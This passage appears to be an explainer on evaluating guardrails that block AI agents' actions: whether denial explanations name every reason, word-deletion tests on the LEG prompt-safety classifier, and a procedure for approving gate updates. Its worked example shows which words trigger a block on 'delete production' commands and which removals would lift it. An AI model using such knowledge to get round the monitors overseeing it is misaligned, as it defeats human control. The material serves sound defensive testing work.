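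Arunkumar V applied this test to 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for denials under seven sets of rules, from software permissions to student aid. When a denial had several reasons, checking whether an explanation named a true one predicted no better than chance whether acting on it could work. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left an applicant who followed them still denied. Model judges asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

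Decisions in this study followed exact rules, so a program could calculate every reason for them. A learned critic doesn't provide a complete list of reasons, but a tester can approximate the check by making the change its explanation calls for and resubmitting the action. If the critic then blocks the action for something that was already wrong the first time, the first explanation was incomplete. Asking for every rule that causes a denial helped all the open models with room to improve. It should also save an agent some attempts, and so some of the denials that count towards its limit.

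### Deleting words

Small encoders don't write explanations, but some can mark the words that influenced their verdicts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes LEG, a classifier that labels both a prompt and each word in it as safe or unsafe. To test the word labels, the researchers hid the one, two or three words that LEG was most confident were unsafe and ran it again. The more words they hid, the further its performance fell, so the marked words affect the verdict. A tester can hide the same number of randomly chosen words to find out how much the marked words matter compared with the rest of the prompt.

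Deleting the marked words to see whether the verdict changes is only one way to test an explanation. Another is to check whether those words alone are enough to produce the verdict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures like these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a critic blocks any command that contains both `delete` and `production`, or both `upload` and `secrets`, and an agent drafts a command with all four words. One explanation of the block marks `delete` and `production`. These words are enough to cause a block, but removing them doesn't lift it because the other pair remains. Another explanation marks `delete` and `upload`. Removing these words lifts the block, though they aren't enough to cause one. A developer needs the first explanation to see which rule the command broke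 and the second to see what would unblock it.

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so a tester can swap words instead. The verdict should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as renaming a branch from `old-login` to `kill-login`, and should change after a relevant one, such as replacing the owner's name.

### Accepting an update

Jing and colleagues propose that a changed gate should pass three checks. It has to block the forbidden operations it is meant to block, return usable decisions, and keep allowing a list of lawful requests that the company chose beforehand. A newly allowed request can't make up for one lost from the list. With repeats and replays added, a company could proceed as follows:

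1. Before testing, list the requests that the gate must allow, pair each with a forbidden version, and set limits on the miss rate and the false-block rate.
2. Run the old and new versions several times on the same cases, using the production software.
3. Count unusable decisions separately, and fix their cause before comparing any other results.
4. List every gained and lost request, and reject the update if a required request fails in any run or its forbidden version gets through.
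5. Replay recent logs through both versions and have people label the disagreements, or a random sample of them if there are too many.
6. Rerun whole tasks in an isolated environment, then release the update to a small share of users and keep the old model, prompt and threshold ready to restore.
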